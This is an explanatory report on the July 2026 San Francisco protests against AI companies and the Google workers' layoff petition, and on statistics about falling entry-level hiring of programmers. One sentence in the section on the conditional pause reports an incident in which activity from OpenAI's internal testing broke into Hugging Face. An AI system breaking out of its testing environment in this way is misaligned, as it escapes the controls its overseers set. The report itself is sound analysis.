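# New programmers who cannot find work, and the July 2026 AI protests in the San Francisco Bay Area

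## The July 2026 protests and what they demanded

In July 2026, two protests against large AI companies took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, with no demands in common. On Saturday 11 July, hundreds of people joined a campaign group's march between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They wanted the chief executives to promise to pause the development of more powerful systems under certain conditions. On Thursday 16 July, a trade union held a rally of Google employees at the company's headquarters in Mountain View, where they delivered a petition for better protection against layoffs.

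The march and the Google petition came during a long run of job cuts across the technology industry. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that close to 400,000 tech workers had lost their jobs since 2025 as of mid-June, more than 150,000 of them in 2026. Some employers attributed the cuts to their growing focus on AI. Some of the tech workers who protested pointed to programmers looking for a first or second job as evidence that AI was already hurting employment, but neither the marchers' formal demand nor the Google petition mentioned these programmers.

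### The march of 11 July

Stop the AI Race, the group led by Michaël Trazzi that organised the July march, had made the same request at an earlier one. On 21 March 2026 its supporters walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters, while the group's event page lists 189 people as having gone. One marcher titled an account of it *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. A larger march had taken place in London three weeks earlier. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group that helped to organise it, counted more than 300 people marching past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

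The second San Francisco march was supposed to be larger. Stop the AI Race first announced it on its event page for 27 June, with a route from 500 Howard Street south to OpenAI, then west to xAI, ending in Dolores Park. The organisers later postponed it by two weeks, made OpenAI the starting point and replaced xAI with Google DeepMind.

The marchers met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, a district of new office buildings south of downtown. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, photographed them crossing the Fourth Street drawbridge on the way to Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as the last stop. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, described a polite, slightly goofy procession with a marching band, which passed the baseball stadium during a game. A supporter's post on the Effective Altruism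 Forum, *you should come to the ai protest* (2026), had promised speeches at all three offices between noon and 3 p.m. and a police escort throughout.

The size of the crowd is uncertain. Hunter, who covered the march for the local news site Mission Local, wrote "hundreds"; Sloan, who marched, wrote "low hundreds". Both appear to be estimates by eye. By either estimate, the July march was larger than the one in March and in the same range as London's. The crowd was modest for a city where AI companies employ thousands.

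Some banners carried other groups' slogans. Hunter's photographs show a large orange one under the OpenAI building's sky bridge that read "PAUSE AI", which is both a demand and the name of the campaign group behind the London march. A blue one read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE", nearly word for word the core message of Evitable, a new non-profit that wants to end the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The march's organisers, Stop the AI Race, asked for much less than Stop AI, a similarly named San Francisco group. According to Gazetteer SF, Stop AI's members want a permanent international ban on developing AI because they think it will probably lead to human extinction.

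The protesters marched for several reasons, including jobs. According to the forum post, the expected marchers included people concerned about data centres' water use, people who refuse to use AI at all, and people worried about child abuse material and teenage suicide. The post also gives its own reasons for a pause: a fall in the value of human labour to zero, the concentration of power, and catastrophic or existential risk. The first is a forecast about everybody's labour under much stronger AI, which is a different concern from a graduate failing to get interviews this year. In August, *Berceau de l'intelligence artificielle, la région de San Francisco* (2026), a French article drawing on Los Angeles Times interviews and reposted by IsraelValley, likewise described Bay Area groups who saw a threat to jobs and to humanity.

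The organisers' event page focuses on promises by AI leaders and companies, and does not mention jobs. At the Davos meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would be open to a conditional pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with another lab that gets closer to artificial general intelligence. The organisers complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped a commitment in February to pause if its AI became too dangerous, and that OpenAI had been weakening its safety commitments while restructuring as a for-profit company.

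### The conditional pause

The march had one formal demand. According to Sloan's transcription, the demand was that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

The condition is meant to answer the standard objection to stopping, that a company that stops alone only hands the lead to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had held back together. A conditional pledge removes the risk of going first. If a company signs and its rivals refuse, its condition has not been met and it can carry on as before.

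The pledge by itself would not require any lab to stop. If all the labs signed, each would have promised to stop when the others stop, and they could all keep that promise by continuing. Somebody would still have to set a date, or make a first move that the others could check. Trazzi seems to have seen the pledge as a first stage. Once everyone had agreed to it, he told Campbell in March, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI". The pledge also requires the others to stop "credibly", so a lab would need some way of knowing that a competitor, possibly in China, had really stopped training new models.

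A pause on these terms would halt work on more capable models but would not withdraw current ones. Sloan said explicitly that the march was not a call to outlaw language models, and cited a point often made by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that even if development stopped at once, businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb what already exists. Employers could therefore have kept using the coding assistants they had in July 2026 and found new work for them. The one-sentence demand also includes no length for the pause and no definition of a frontier model.

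Of the three companies, Anthropic had come closest to the demand before the march. Sloan quoted a recent post from the company's Anthropic Institute, which said it would be valuable to have the option to slow down or pause. The institute committed to researching systems that would let developers verify each other's restraint. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan thought this had the spirit of the march's demand, "encumbered by a few extra clauses". But the institute stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment, and it depended on verification systems that nobody had yet built. The institute's condition was more generous than the marchers' in one respect, since it covered only developers at or near the frontier, who may be fewer than all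 the major labs in the world.

Talk of slowing down spread quickly over the following weeks. Axios reported that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, whereas the marchers had addressed chief executives. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also speaking of discussions about the need to slow down. It is not clear that the march caused any of this. Fortune (2026) linked the alarm to an incident in which activity from OpenAI's internal testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

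In September, *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) noted that Amodei had endorsed slowing the race. The street protests did not grow as the idea gained support. About two dozen people attended Stop the AI Race's rally on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In October, activists returned to OpenAI's headquarters for a nationwide protest, and this time they also wanted Congress to regulate (KQED, 2026, *'Freeze AI Now'*).

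### The Google rally of 16 July

The Google event instead grew out of organising by employees with grievances against their own employers. Bansal described several cases from the spring of 2026. In April more than 600 workers whom Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for higher severance pay and longer health cover. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, but those also brought no results. In early May Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise to try to stop the company from supplying AI for military use. On 12 May Meta employees in at least five American offices put up flyers for a petition against the Model Capability Initiative, a programme under which Meta records how its staff use their computers, including mouse movements and keystrokes, to train AI models. More than 1,600 people signed the petition. In June Meta let employees pause the recording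 for up to 30 minutes at a time. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labour at Columbia University, told Bansal that rolling layoffs and the promise of automated programming had left tech workers feeling far more precarious than five or ten years earlier.

An older campaign was under way at Google, where the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company, began holding forums on job security in August 2024 and launched an internal petition in January 2025. The petition had about 400 signatures at its launch and 2,000 that April. The union's *Googlers for Job Security* page records more than 3,800 by April 2026, and there were over 4,500 by July. The Next Web's *Google workers rally at Mountain View HQ* (2026) attributed some of the campaign's momentum to the latest round of cuts at Meta, around 8,000 jobs.

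On the morning of 16 July, about 20 workers took the petition to the executives' offices. Quartz (2026) reported that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and the senior vice presidents Rick Osterloh and Nick Fox were all out, so the workers slid copies under their doors. At the office of Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, a staff member agreed to pass the petition on. A rally followed. ABC7's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) put the crowd at more than 100 and The Next Web at roughly 100, while KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reported "dozens". One speaker described a colleague who brought a four-year-old to the office for "take your child to work day" and learned there that the job was gone.

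The number of signatures is a better measure of support than the size of the crowd. The union has about 1,400 members, so most of the signers must be non-members. The signers make up a little over two per cent of Alphabet's global workforce of nearly 191,000, but that comparison is somewhat unfair because the union addressed its petition to staff in the United States and Canada.

The signers made four demands, which the union sets out on its campaign page:

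- Guaranteed severance: everyone whom Google lays off should get a package at least equal to those it offered in January 2023, when it cut about 12,000 jobs. The union says the packages have shrunk since.
- Voluntary exits first: Google should offer buyouts, on terms no worse than the guaranteed severance, before it forces anyone out.
- Severance as leave: workers should be able to take the money as extended paid leave instead of a lump sum. They would stay on the payroll for longer, which matters most to people whose right to remain in the country depends on a work visa.
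- No quotas in performance ratings: managers should rate people on their work, without having to fit a fixed share of staff into each grade.

Reports differ on the last demand. KQED, citing Meghan Day, a senior software engineer who spoke at the rally, reported that workers wanted to end the whole review system, known inside Google as GRAD (Googler Reviews and Development). But the union's written demand would leave ratings in place. Google has denied forcing any particular distribution of ratings, according to TechSpot.

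商傳媒's *Google員工連署籲提高裁員透明度 逾4,500人支持改善資遣制度* (2026), a report from a Taiwanese news service, stresses that nobody asked Google to stop laying people off. It adds that the organisers had given the company two weeks to reply. Google did not comment to the press. The union leaders' accounts of the day differ in tone. They described to KQED a productive conversation with a member of Pichai's staff, but when Parul Koul, the union's president and a Google software engineer, spoke to TechSpot, she mostly described being shut out.

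The union could already claim to have won part of one demand. Since the campaign began, Google had offered voluntary exit packages to more than 70,000 employees, though Quartz noted that this was the number eligible, not the number who left. According to the union, Pichai said the company had introduced the offers after listening to employees.

AI was more a part of the rally's background than of the petition. Koul's complaint was about profit, since Google's market value had risen from over $1 trillion to over $4 trillion in the same years that management blamed "economic headwinds" for the layoffs. TechSpot noted that Oracle and the payments company Block had linked their cuts to AI, but Google had not confirmed AI as the reason for its own. All four demands protect people who already work at Google, and none addresses how many new programmers the company hires.

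## What protesters said about programmers who cannot find work

The protesters who mentioned early-career programmers, people looking for a first or second software job, seem to have been talking about them as a group rather than about particular people. In KQED's and ABC7's reports of the Google rally and Sloan's account of the march, no graduate describes a failed job search, and no engineer describes a junior job their team had stopped filling.

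### The workers' own accounts

The speakers at Google talked mostly about layoffs. Parul Koul, the union president, described "an environment driven by fear", in which colleagues might be set against one another and people were never sure how long they would keep their jobs. Koul was speaking for current employees, while two other speakers, whom KQED did not name, told of colleagues who had already been laid off. One was a parent who learned of the layoff on "take your child to work day". The others had lost their visa sponsorship along with their jobs and might have to leave the country.

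The Google rally was held by employees, so it was unlikely to include accounts from programmers who had never been hired. The San Francisco march was open to anyone, and unemployed programmers may well have joined it. Futurism reported that the same organisers' earlier protest, in March, drew former tech industry workers, along with researchers and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. But former tech workers may have been laid off, retired or resigned on principle, and all of them had held jobs in the industry, unlike new programmers looking for their first.

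Two workers in other Bay Area campaigns had complaints about technology that were unrelated to a shortage of first jobs. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google and an organiser with the Tech Workers Coalition, told KQED for *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he had kept politics out of the office until 2023. He changed his mind over what he saw Google and Amazon doing to support Israel's military campaign in Gaza. At a South Bay labour rally that San José Spotlight covered, Tajinder Singh, a security officer, said that security companies use mobile apps to track guards throughout their shifts.

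Even a good collection of job seekers' stories would not have shown whether AI was the reason new programmers could not find work. Rejected applicants seldom know whether the employer bought AI tools, preferred someone with ten years' experience or cancelled the post.

### From the example to a pause

To get from unemployed graduates to a slowdown in AI development takes four steps, and the protesters did not spell all of them out.

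1. New programmers cannot find work. Protesters said this.
2. AI now does the tasks that employers used to hire them for. Protesters blamed AI for the harm, but this account of how it happens is supplied here to complete the argument.
3. Other occupations will follow. The forum post that advertised the march came close to this with its forecast that the value of human labour would fall to zero. The inference from programmers to everybody else is again supplied.
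4. AI companies should therefore slow down. The marchers certainly wanted a pause, but their organisers gave a different reason for it.

The third step is weaker than it looks because programming is an unusual occupation. Computers can test much of the code automatically, models can learn from vast amounts of code on the internet, and programmers are quick to adopt new software. New programmers might be the first of many groups to lose out or they might be a special case, and their experience alone cannot show which.

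The fourth step also assumes that slowing development would reduce the losses. A conditional pause would leave employers with the coding tools they already have, so it would not bring back jobs that those tools had replaced. The example therefore works better as a warning about the next generation of models than as a complaint that a pause could remedy. Someone could also accept the first three steps but want a response that does not involve slowing AI down, such as severance standards or wider unemployment insurance. KQED noted that both were among the policy options in an executive order on preparing for job disruption from AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed in May.

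### Why the example suits the movement

Michaël Trazzi, the leader of Stop the AI Race, put the risk of human extinction ahead of jobs. At the time of the March protest, Futurism quoted him as saying that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race, especially human extinction". One of the smaller signs in Hunter's photographs of the July march reads as a plea not to be killed.

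A danger from machines that do not yet exist is hard to campaign on, because nobody can point to a victim. But a passer-by may know an unemployed graduate. People can also check a claim about the present labour market against statistics, without needing an opinion about future machines. Those statistics could also refute the claim. If hiring recovered, or high interest rates turned out to explain the slump, a campaign that had relied on the example of unemployed graduates would lose credibility on its other warnings too.

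Computer science students trained for the field that is building these systems, so it is difficult to dismiss them as people who fear technology because they do not understand it. Much of AI research also consists of writing and testing code, so a system that can do a junior programmer's work has some of the skills it would need to do a junior researcher's. If AI is in fact displacing new programmers, that is evidence for the development Trazzi fears, but only weak evidence, because routine coding is a long way from choosing which experiments to run.

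Unions have more reason to care about employment than about hypothetical superintelligence. KQED reported in October that AI and ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, were giving Silicon Valley's white-collar staff new reasons to unionise, after they had mostly kept away from organised labour. Unions elsewhere had already added AI to their usual demands. On 20 May 2026, members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger protections against AI, affordable health care, guaranteed hybrid work and pay that keeps up with the cost of living.

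But a graduate who has never had a programming job is hard for a union to represent. They have no employer to bargain with, and the usual protections, such as guaranteed severance, go to people a company has already hired. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, called for organising that goes beyond "a narrow focus on labor law and shop floor issues". Unions would need something like this to represent people still looking for a first job.

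### One demand or many

Talking about jobs risks weakening the appeal of a campaign built on a single demand. Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march organised around "the diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He came because this one had a concrete demand that companies could conceivably meet, and he said he was there in support of "simplicity and clarity" as much as anything else. He did have economic worries, and thought nobody disputed that AI has profound effects on the economy that are very difficult to plan around. He took this as a reason for caution, with deliberation "measured in countries and years", and did not ask for anything on employment.

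The narrow demand also made it easier to invite people who work at AI companies. The forum post *you should come to the ai protest* addressed employees who worried that they would be protesting against their own company. It said the companies had signaled openness to a pause in principle but had not committed to one, so staff would be marching "in support of a shared goal". It also said that they might still face trouble with human resources, and mentioned the sections of California's Labor Code that protect employees' political activity. A demand to stop automating programmers' work would have been much harder to present as a shared goal, because these companies sell coding tools.

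The case for a wider coalition is largely that it could bring in more people. The march drew hundreds, while 4,500 Google employees signed a petition about their working lives. Signing a petition is easier than marching on a Saturday, so the comparison overstates the petition's support, but it does suggest how many tech workers will act on job security. The Tech Workers Coalition, Carroll's group, wants both better working conditions and a say in how the technology its members build affects other people. Those members have less reason to turn up for a campaign that is only about frontier models.

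The two sides are closer than they seem, because people can support one demand for many reasons. At the July march, people with very different worries made a single request. Protesters can cite programmers' unemployment as another reason for that request without changing what they ask the chief executives to sign. Making jobs a second demand would cause trouble, because some supporters of the first would reject its terms.

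The public may not hear a protest's demand even when there is only one. When Stop the AI Race rallied outside the Dreamforce conference in September, Torrez, reporting for the television station KTVU, introduced the protesters as people expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence", which is almost the message Sloan had said he would not march for.

### Before and after July

Protesters in San Francisco were talking about jobs at least a year before the July 2026 march. Stop AI, the group that wants a permanent ban, called a protest for 25 July 2025 under the slogan "Close OpenAI!". Its appeal began, "OpenAI is threatening our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives." The group then demanded that the United States government shut the company down. It referred to jobs in general and did not single out programmers.

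Stop the AI Race focused on a narrower request from early on, a conditional pause. According to its event page, the request dates back to a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025, where it was the main demand.

By the autumn, jobs had gone from being a reason for the protests to being part of the demands. Protesters who marched on 14 November 2026 called on companies to stop automating labour. Taken literally, this demand goes further than a conditional pause in the way that matters most to early-career programmers, because it covers how employers use the AI they already have. It is also harder to define, because programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the first compilers, the programs that translate written code into machine instructions, and a company would need to know which kinds of automation to give up.

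## How far the hiring of new programmers has fallen

Computer science students who graduated from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in May 2026 had better prospects than most, but they too had worried about finding work. The Washington Post interviewed several of them for a story unrelated to the July protests. In that story, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Congrats, new grads! Welcome to job market hell* (2026), Theo Urban estimated sending hundreds of applications for summer internships. "I didn't count because it's depressing," Urban said. Urban later got four job offers and took one from a large Silicon Valley company. Audrey Hasson was about to join a start-up of roughly 12 people that helps the public use government health services. Ashveen Banga had chosen a one-year graduate programme in AI, robotics and sensors, partly hoping that knowing about hardware would give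 some protection against AI.

None of the three was out of work, and the university's surveys suggest they were typical. Nearly all graduates of its computer science school find a job or go on to further study within six months. The typical starting salary in 2025 was $140,000, about the same as in 2022 after inflation, though only about half of respondents disclosed their pay. Graduates now go to a wider range of employers. In 2022 five technology companies, led by Meta, Google and Amazon, took about half of the new bachelor's graduates who went straight to work. In 2025 the biggest employers took less than 32%. Over the same period the number of employers hiring from the school, at all degree levels, rose from 267 to 367.

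These graduates have gone to less famous employers, and some decline in hiring at the largest companies was likely after a peak year in 2022. But smaller companies that can now recruit from Carnegie Mellon have less reason to recruit from less selective universities. If there are too few first jobs, graduates of those universities will probably be the first who fail to find one.

### Hires at technology companies

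SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, uses its own database of more than 650 million people to estimate how many new graduates the industry hires. In May 2025 it reported that the 15 technology companies with the highest market value had hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023 and over 50% fewer than in 2019. New graduates made up 7% of those companies' hires. In June 2026 SignalFire (2026) reported that entry-level hiring had fallen by roughly 65% since 2019.

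SignalFire changed the group of companies between its two estimates, so the figures do not show that hiring fell a further 15 points in a year. The newer estimate covers 12 named companies, including Uber, Airbnb, Block and Stripe as well as giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft. SignalFire's estimate of the fall at start-ups went from over 30% to about 76%, but the 2025 report included somewhat more mature start-ups, and this change of definition could account for a good part of the increase.

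The size of the fall also depends on the base year. Hiring at the 12 companies, for jobs at every level, peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level. It is now 25% below the 2019 level and 54% below the peak.

Hiring has fallen much more for new graduates than for experienced staff. If total hiring is at 75% of its 2019 level and entry-level hiring is at 35%, the entry-level share of all hires has dropped by slightly more than half. If the 12 companies hired as many people as in 2019 but kept today's entry-level share, new graduates would still get fewer than half the jobs they got then.

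CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes the 65% drop as covering workers with less than one year of experience, which would include new designers and marketers as well as programmers. SignalFire found that the 12 companies were hiring 48% fewer designers and 36% fewer marketers than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers. Hiring of new programmers may therefore have fallen by less than 65%, or it may have fallen just as much while companies hired experienced engineers instead.

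Outsiders cannot check SignalFire's database, but one of its findings fits Carnegie Mellon's surveys. SignalFire reported that 2025 graduates of the 20 top-ranked American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than the class of 2022 to get a job at one of the 12 companies. At Carnegie Mellon, the share of graduates hired by the biggest employers fell by more than a third over the same three years.

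### Job advertisements

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of American software development postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. No other field had as big a boom and bust, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). Software listings more than doubled by 2022. By February 2025 they were 35% below their level of five years earlier, although listings for all jobs were 10% above it.

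Software job postings have partly recovered since. The index rose from about 66 in early February 2025 to 72 on 1 May 2026, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that software postings rose almost 15% between late February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

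Overall demand for software developers was rising when the protesters marched, but mostly for experienced people. Senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and junior and mid-level roles together made up the other 29%. Postings with AI in the job title, many of them also senior, made up 37% of the growth.

Some news reports do not separate junior developers from the rest. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, said that hiring had cooled for entry-level developers, but the evidence it linked to was the Indeed index, which covers developers at every level and had risen over the previous year.

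The recovery may have stopped by the autumn. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled, based on data that included openings at more than 9,000 technology companies.

Job postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring. One posting can lead to several hires or none, and SignalFire noted in 2025 that companies were advertising junior roles and then filling them with experienced engineers.

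Competition for openings has grown. Students in the class of 2026 had sent 23 applications for every full-time job, compared with 11 for the class of 2023, according to *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (Central Washington University Career Services, 2026). These figures are not specific to computer science, and part of the increase may be because software has made applying quicker.

### Unemployment among computer science graduates

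The largest technology companies employ only a small share of each graduating class. High-tech industries as a whole employ about one in ten college-educated workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026). Hiring at a dozen companies could therefore fall steeply without affecting most graduates.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes unemployment rates by subject for graduates aged 22 to 27. Techstrong.it (2026), a technology news site, compared several subjects in the latest table, which came out in February 2026 and describes 2024:

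| Degree subject | Median pay early in career | Unemployed | Underemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | $58,000 | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 7.8% | 15.8% |

Graduates are underemployed if they work in jobs that typically do not require a degree. The New York Fed (2026) treats a job as requiring one if at least half of the people who do it say a bachelor's degree is necessary.

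So computer science graduates were more likely than others to be unemployed, but much less likely to have a job below their qualifications. If the underemployment rate is a share of graduates in work, about 75% of the computer science graduates who wanted a job had one at graduate level, compared with 58% across all subjects. Techstrong.it suggests this may be partly because graduates who expect to find a suitable job eventually keep looking, and so count as unemployed, when others would have taken a job below their qualifications. The table does not show how many became programmers, because a computer science graduate who becomes an accountant also has a graduate-level job.

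The unemployment rate for computer science graduates was 6.1% in the previous year's table, which covers 2023. The rise to 7.0% may be partly chance, because the survey behind the table reaches few young graduates in any one subject. Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* calculated that, given the margin of error, the true 2023 rate for computer engineers could have been anywhere from 4% to 11%, compared with the published 7.5%.

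Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, got a somewhat more reliable result by pooling six computing subjects. Unemployment among recent graduates in these subjects rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023. Even so, 90% of them had jobs in 2023, a higher share than in the decade before the pandemic. This share is useful because it counts graduates who have stopped looking for work as not employed, whereas the unemployment rate leaves them out.

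The New York Fed has no figures by subject for 2025 or for 2026, the year the July protesters were talking about. Its more recent numbers cover graduates of all subjects. Their unemployment rate rose from 3.6% in March 2019 to 5.6% in March 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. It then fell to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in more than a year, while underemployment edged up to 42.5%. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, likewise found no unusual jump that summer.

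A preliminary analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a research centre on education and work, found that job prospects for young computer science graduates had clearly worsened but were still better than those of graduates in most other subjects, according to the Washington Post. The analysis runs through the class of 2025. The institute's president, Matt Sigelman, called the belief that these graduates were professionally doomed "very much exaggerated".

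### Enrolment in computer science

Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment rose by 0.2%, and enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%.

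The decline seems to be getting steeper for undergraduates. Computer science enrolment at four-year colleges was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026). The clearinghouse also followed students who started bachelor's degrees in autumn 2024. A year later, 85.0% of those in computer science were still studying, the lowest share among the ten most popular fields, compared with 93.1% in engineering.

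Enrolment reflects what students expect of the job market, and they may be wrong. In a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation that Axios (2026) reported in April, 16% of college students said they had changed their subject because of what AI might do, including 25% of students in technology subjects.

Someone who avoided computer science in autumn 2026 would normally have graduated in 2030, so the latest falls in enrolment will not reduce competition for first jobs for several years. The number of computer science graduates is already falling at some universities. Bensen (2026) reported in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* that Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of almost 14%. As such declines spread, new-graduate hiring figures will become harder to interpret, since companies may hire fewer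 new programmers only because there are fewer to hire.

### Tech jobs in the Bay Area

San Francisco lost roughly 30,000 tech jobs in three years, according to Census Bureau data that Axios cited in April 2026. The Next Web's *New York has more tech workers than San Francisco* reported a smaller loss for the whole Bay Area. It cited the property firm CBRE, which counted 375,730 tech jobs there in 2025, 23,900 fewer than in 2022. Unless tech jobs grew elsewhere in the region, the two sources probably define tech jobs differently or cover different years.

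Companies were still doing a good deal of hiring, which neither total shows. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, according to CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), while its tech workforce was 6% smaller than in 2022. Axios reported that AI companies were competing fiercely for a small pool of top talent. New graduates are seldom in that pool, and Axios described much of the rest of the industry as still struggling.

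The wider local economy looks healthier than its technology sector. San Francisco had 1.12 million jobs of all kinds in early 2026, 9,100 more than a year before, according to CoStar's *San Francisco office-using employment increased year over year despite tech layoffs* (2026). The state's count for San Francisco includes neighbouring San Mateo County, which is why it exceeds the city's population.

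Job advertisements in San Francisco fell by 37% between February 2020 and October 2025, according to Axios' *San Francisco's job market slows amid tech layoffs* (2025). Employers can therefore employ more people than a year earlier and still advertise few openings. None of these local figures separates beginners from experienced workers, so they show the overall job market but not how the region's new programmers fared in it.

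### How newcomers lose out without layoffs

People can be shut out of an occupation even if nobody in it loses a job. Suppose a firm has 100 junior programmers. Each year 40% of them are promoted or leave, and the firm hires 40 new ones, so the number stays at 100. Then the firm cuts hiring to 20 a year.

| Year after the cut | Juniors at the start | Move up or leave | Newly hired | Juniors at the end | Laid off |
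|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 20 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 | 68 | about 27 | 20 | about 61 | 0 |

The number of juniors keeps falling towards 50, the level at which 20 new hires a year replace the 40% who move on. In the first three years, the firm does not hire 60 people it would once have hired.

Layoff counts, such as the nearly 400,000 tech workers who had lost their jobs since 2025, leave out those 60 because a company cannot lay off someone it never hired. Layoffs can still hurt newcomers indirectly, because laid-off workers compete with them for jobs. SignalFire reported that tech companies had more experienced candidates per opening than at any other time in the past decade.

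Unemployment figures include only some of the 60. A graduate with no job who is looking for programming work counts as unemployed. One who works in a café while applying counts as employed, and one who goes back to university is not in the New York Fed's figures.

The number of juniors employed also falls more slowly than hiring. The invented firm halves its hiring at once, but a year later it has only 20% fewer juniors, and it never has fewer than half as many as before. Employment figures for young programmers therefore show a much smaller drop at first than the one applicants face.

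In some cases they will see no change. Suppose people stay in their jobs longer because the job market is weak, so only 20 of the 100 juniors move up or leave each year. The firm then needs only 20 new hires a year to keep 100 juniors. Half of the usual openings have disappeared, although the firm has not laid anyone off or reduced its number of juniors.

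## The case that AI is a main cause

People who blame AI for the shortage of entry-level programming jobs point out that companies still want experienced engineers. According to SignalFire's latest figures, early-stage start-ups hired 7% more engineers in 2025 than in 2019, but far fewer new graduates. Startup Fortune wrote in *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) that companies "kept the senior engineer and dropped the apprenticeship". On this view, AI has made beginners less useful to employers without reducing the need for people who can direct and check the work.

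### Why AI would affect juniors first

Software teams traditionally gave junior programmers small, well-specified tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or writing tests for a finished feature. A senior engineer decided what the team needed, described the task and reviewed the result. A coding agent is an AI system that can edit a program's files, run its tests and correct its own errors. It needs the same sort of description and returns the same sort of work for review, so it can replace the junior programmer without changing the senior engineer's job much.

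Agents have only recently become good enough for this. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) cite AI scores on software engineering tests that rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. As of late 2026, the best agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well beyond a typical first assignment. They still make mistakes, and finding them takes experience that new graduates lack.

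Researchers have repeatedly found in experiments that AI helps less experienced workers most, including junior software developers, which ought to make juniors a better bargain for employers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), a Harvard study revised in May 2026, offers a way to reconcile this with falling demand for juniors. The experiments measure how well people do a fixed task, whereas a company can take the task away from juniors altogether.

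Their model has three effects, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose ten junior programmers work 400 hours a week between them.

| Change | Junior hours needed per week |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 |
| Agents take over tasks that filled 40% of the hours | 240 |
| AI makes juniors 25% more productive at the remaining tasks | 192 |
| Juniors, now more capable, take over 40 hours of senior work | 232 |

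The company now needs fewer than six juniors to produce the same amount of software. Only the last change favours the juniors, and it is too small here to offset the other two. But the example, like the model, assumes that the company's output stays the same. If software became cheaper and customers bought 72% more of it, the company would need all ten juniors again.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also mention an effect on training that their model leaves out. Employers recover part of the cost of training juniors through the routine work those juniors do. Once an agent does that work, employers recover much less of the cost, even if they will need senior engineers in ten years.

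### Payroll records

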